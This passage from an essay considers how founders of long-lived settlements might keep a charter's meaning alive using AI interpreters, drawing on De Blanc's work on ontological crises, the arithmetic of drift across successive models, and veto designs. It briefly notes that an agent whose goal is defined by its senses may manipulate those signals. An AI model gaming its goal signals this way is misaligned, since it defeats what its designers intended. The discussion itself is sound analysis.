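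They would still need a way to deal with lasting differences. Forethought suggests that colonies meeting after a long separation could follow a procedure their founders had specified and preserved exactly. Under the charter, for example, both settlements might apply whichever reading gives an individual more protection until their people have voted. The founders would choose this rule before anyone knew whom it would favour.

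### When the founders' concepts no longer fit

Better communication would not help if the settlers' world no longer contained the kinds of things the charter is about. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this problem for an artificial agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. The agent's designers define its goal in terms of its ontology, a model of what things exist and how they behave. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the goal may have no definite meaning in it. For example, designers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal requires.

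De Blanc's proposed remedy is to translate each state in the new ontology back into the old one and use the value it had there:

value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old one × value of the old one)

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent's model is then replaced with one in which the corridor has five positions. A program searched for the translation that best matched the two models' predictions of what the agent would see and where its moves would take it. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new centre position almost equally between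 the two old middle positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal had a value of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

The result would have been less neat if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The new second position would have had a value of 1, but the new middle position would have had a value of 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0, or about 0.5.

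A charter can face the same difficulty. Suppose that in Corran an engineer works as two copies during the day and merges their memories at night, and an officer pauses one copy for a month while the other carries on. The founders' concept of a person assumed one body in one place with one continuous set of memories. A settler locked in the storeroom is like the end of the corridor, because any sensible translation gives the same answer. The half-paused engineer is like the middle, where sensible translations can give different answers. It might be accurate to say that the officer has partly confined a person, but the settlers still have to decide whether to give her a hearing.

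De Blanc's program looked for the translation that best preserved predictions, but to apply the method to a charter, the settlers need a translation that preserves what the founders cared about, and nobody has a formula for that. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. De Blanc ends the paper by observing that people face such crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values.

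A frozen interpreter avoids one version of the crisis because its concepts never change, but the clerk still has to translate the new world into those concepts in every briefing.

Founders might try to avoid the problem by writing the clause in terms of things anyone can observe: "Nobody may spend more than a day behind a locked door without a hearing." De Blanc considers defining an agent's goal in a similar way, by what the agent senses, since the set of possible sensations stays the same when its ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because such signals only stand in for the changes in the world that designers want, and an agent may manipulate them. The clause has the same weakness, because a locked door only stands in for detention. Settlers could apply the clause in any century, but it wouldn't cover an officer who detains a copy by pausing it.

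### One old model or a chain of new ones

The settlement could train a new interpreter in each generation, with the previous one as its teacher, instead of freezing a single interpreter. Each would learn the charter's meaning from its predecessor and learn about the present world from its own surroundings, so nobody would have to explain merged copies to it in the vocabulary of people who had never met one. If Wittgenstein was right that customs and training sustain meaning, a chain of interpreters is also a more natural way to preserve the charter's meaning than a frozen one.

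The obvious danger is that small losses add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new interpreter takes over every fifteen years and keeps 98% of its predecessor's readings. If lost readings never return, about 67% of the original readings would remain after twenty handovers, or three centuries (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). A fixed model would keep all of its readings but could apply them to fewer and fewer of the cases people brought.

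Suppose the last interpreter in the chain understands 95% of the new cases. It would then both understand a case and give the founders' reading of it about 63% of the time (0.67 × 0.95). The fixed model would do better if the clerks could brief it adequately on more than 63% of the cases. But the result depends heavily on the quality of the handovers. About 90% of the readings would survive if each handover kept 99.5% of them, but only 36% would if each kept 95%.

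Nobody knows what the real figure would be. The nearest human evidence Forethought cites concerns dictatorships, and it is mixed. Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

A chain's errors would also be hard to see, because each interpreter would speak the current language and clearly know the settlement well. A persuasive but mistaken argument could convince one generation's interpreter, which would then teach its successor the conclusion. Three handovers later, everyone might have forgotten the argument. The fixed model's failures are more likely to look strange, though some won't.

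Using both would solve part of this problem. If each new interpreter also learned from the original file, it could lose 2% of the original readings without adding to earlier losses, so the twentieth interpreter would still have about 98%. This applies only to cases the original could judge. For merged copies and other new cases, each interpreter would still depend on what its predecessors had worked out.

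The settlers could then leave everyday questions to the current interpreter and take serious disputes to the original. The current interpreter would also be good at writing briefings, since it would know both vocabularies. When the two disagreed, the current interpreter might have learned something relevant or drifted, or the original might have misunderstood the case. Forethought counts a judgement as a sign of drift if it depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which a system encountered the arguments. Ashby and Corran could look for this by comparing their chains, which would have different histories.

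If the losses in the two chains were independent, the invented figures above imply that exactly one settlement would have changed its reading on about 44% of the points where the two began in agreement. Those are the changes we should first suspect of being accidents. Accident would be a less likely explanation if both chains had separately come to treat copies as persons. Even that wouldn't prove they had discovered a truth about copies, because both settlements might have come to depend on copies who refused to work without rights.

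### How far to bind later people

The best reason to give the original interpreter some force is that people who want to reinterpret a charter often have something to gain. A council that is short of computers will find it convenient to conclude that copies aren't persons. A model that the founders sealed three hundred years earlier gains nothing from that conclusion, and the council can't retrain it to be more helpful. Rivals that distrust each other's judges can also consult the same model as a common reference. Forethought adds that certain things, such as basic human rights, might be worth securing for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from becoming permanent.

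A faithful interpreter also preserves the founders' errors. Suppose a colony had left in 1875 with a charter that promised to "carry progress wherever we settle", and had taken TimeCapsuleLLM to interpret it. That model associates "progress" with "empire" and "conquest", and on a map that Grigorian and Yaghoobian made of fifty such words, "dominion" and "missionary" were also close to it. In a modern model, "progress" was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". Flat maps of this kind can distort distances, so the exact positions mean little, but the association would hardly surprise a historian of the period. The model might therefore faithfully interpret the charter as an instruction to conquer the colony's neighbours.

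The same model's training text has about five masculine pronouns for every feminine one (218 million against 43.7 million), so its usage of "person" would come mostly from writing about men. Leaving such imbalances in place does little harm in a research tool, since nobody has to obey it, but a colony that had to obey the model would be bound by the attitudes that historians want to examine.

A more accurate model would still face this objection, perhaps more strongly, because it would transmit the founders' prejudices more exactly. Later generations also never agreed to this arrangement. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements that the dead made, and owe something in return. The settlers likewise never chose the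 charter, but they live in a ship or town that the founders built, and they may also have inherited the habit of not imprisoning people arbitrarily.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which an institution is stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It also describes a much worse way to stay stable, in which a community whose values would prove incoherent on reflection could keep them by preventing anyone from reflecting. A settlement that punished people for disagreeing with the interpreter would be moving in that direction. It might keep its founders' opinion of copies for a thousand years without finding out whether that opinion was right.

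The interpreter could have several roles between being ignored and being obeyed. In the weakest, it is only an adviser, and the council must publish the interpreter's answer but may then do as it likes. This leaves the settlers free to learn, but a council that wants the computers will go ahead whatever the answer is. A stronger version requires the council to give written reasons for departing from the answer, which at least creates a record that others can challenge.

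A delaying veto would go further. If the interpreter found that a measure breached the charter, the council would have to wait a year, or win a two-thirds vote, before going ahead. That would stop an officer who needed a quick result but not a community that had changed its mind. A full veto, which only a formal amendment could overcome, gives more protection. But whoever controls the description of the case then comes close to controlling the law, so the briefing becomes much more valuable to anyone who wants to influence the outcome.

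The veto could also work in one direction only, letting the interpreter delay attempts to narrow a protection but not attempts to extend one. The settlers could then decide for themselves that copies are persons, but the interpreter could delay them if they tried to take that status away from someone the founders had clearly included. This would deal with many of the founders' prejudices, which mostly excluded people, but not every conflict, because protecting one person can burden another. If copies have a right to run, somebody has to give up computing time, and that person may also claim a right under the charter.

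This delaying veto seems the most defensible, provided that it applies only to clauses protecting individuals, and only when the interpreter gives the same answer to briefings from both sides. It should probably also weaken over time. Forethought imagines institutions that become more stable as their members grow more confident about what they want to keep, but a settlement with a frozen interpreter has reason to do the reverse. In the first century, many people will still read the founders' language easily, and most disputes will resemble the sealed cases. By the third, fewer people will be able to question the interpreter, and more of its answers will concern things no founder judged. The charter could require a two-thirds vote to override the veto at first, a simple majority after a hundred years, and only a published reply after two hundred.
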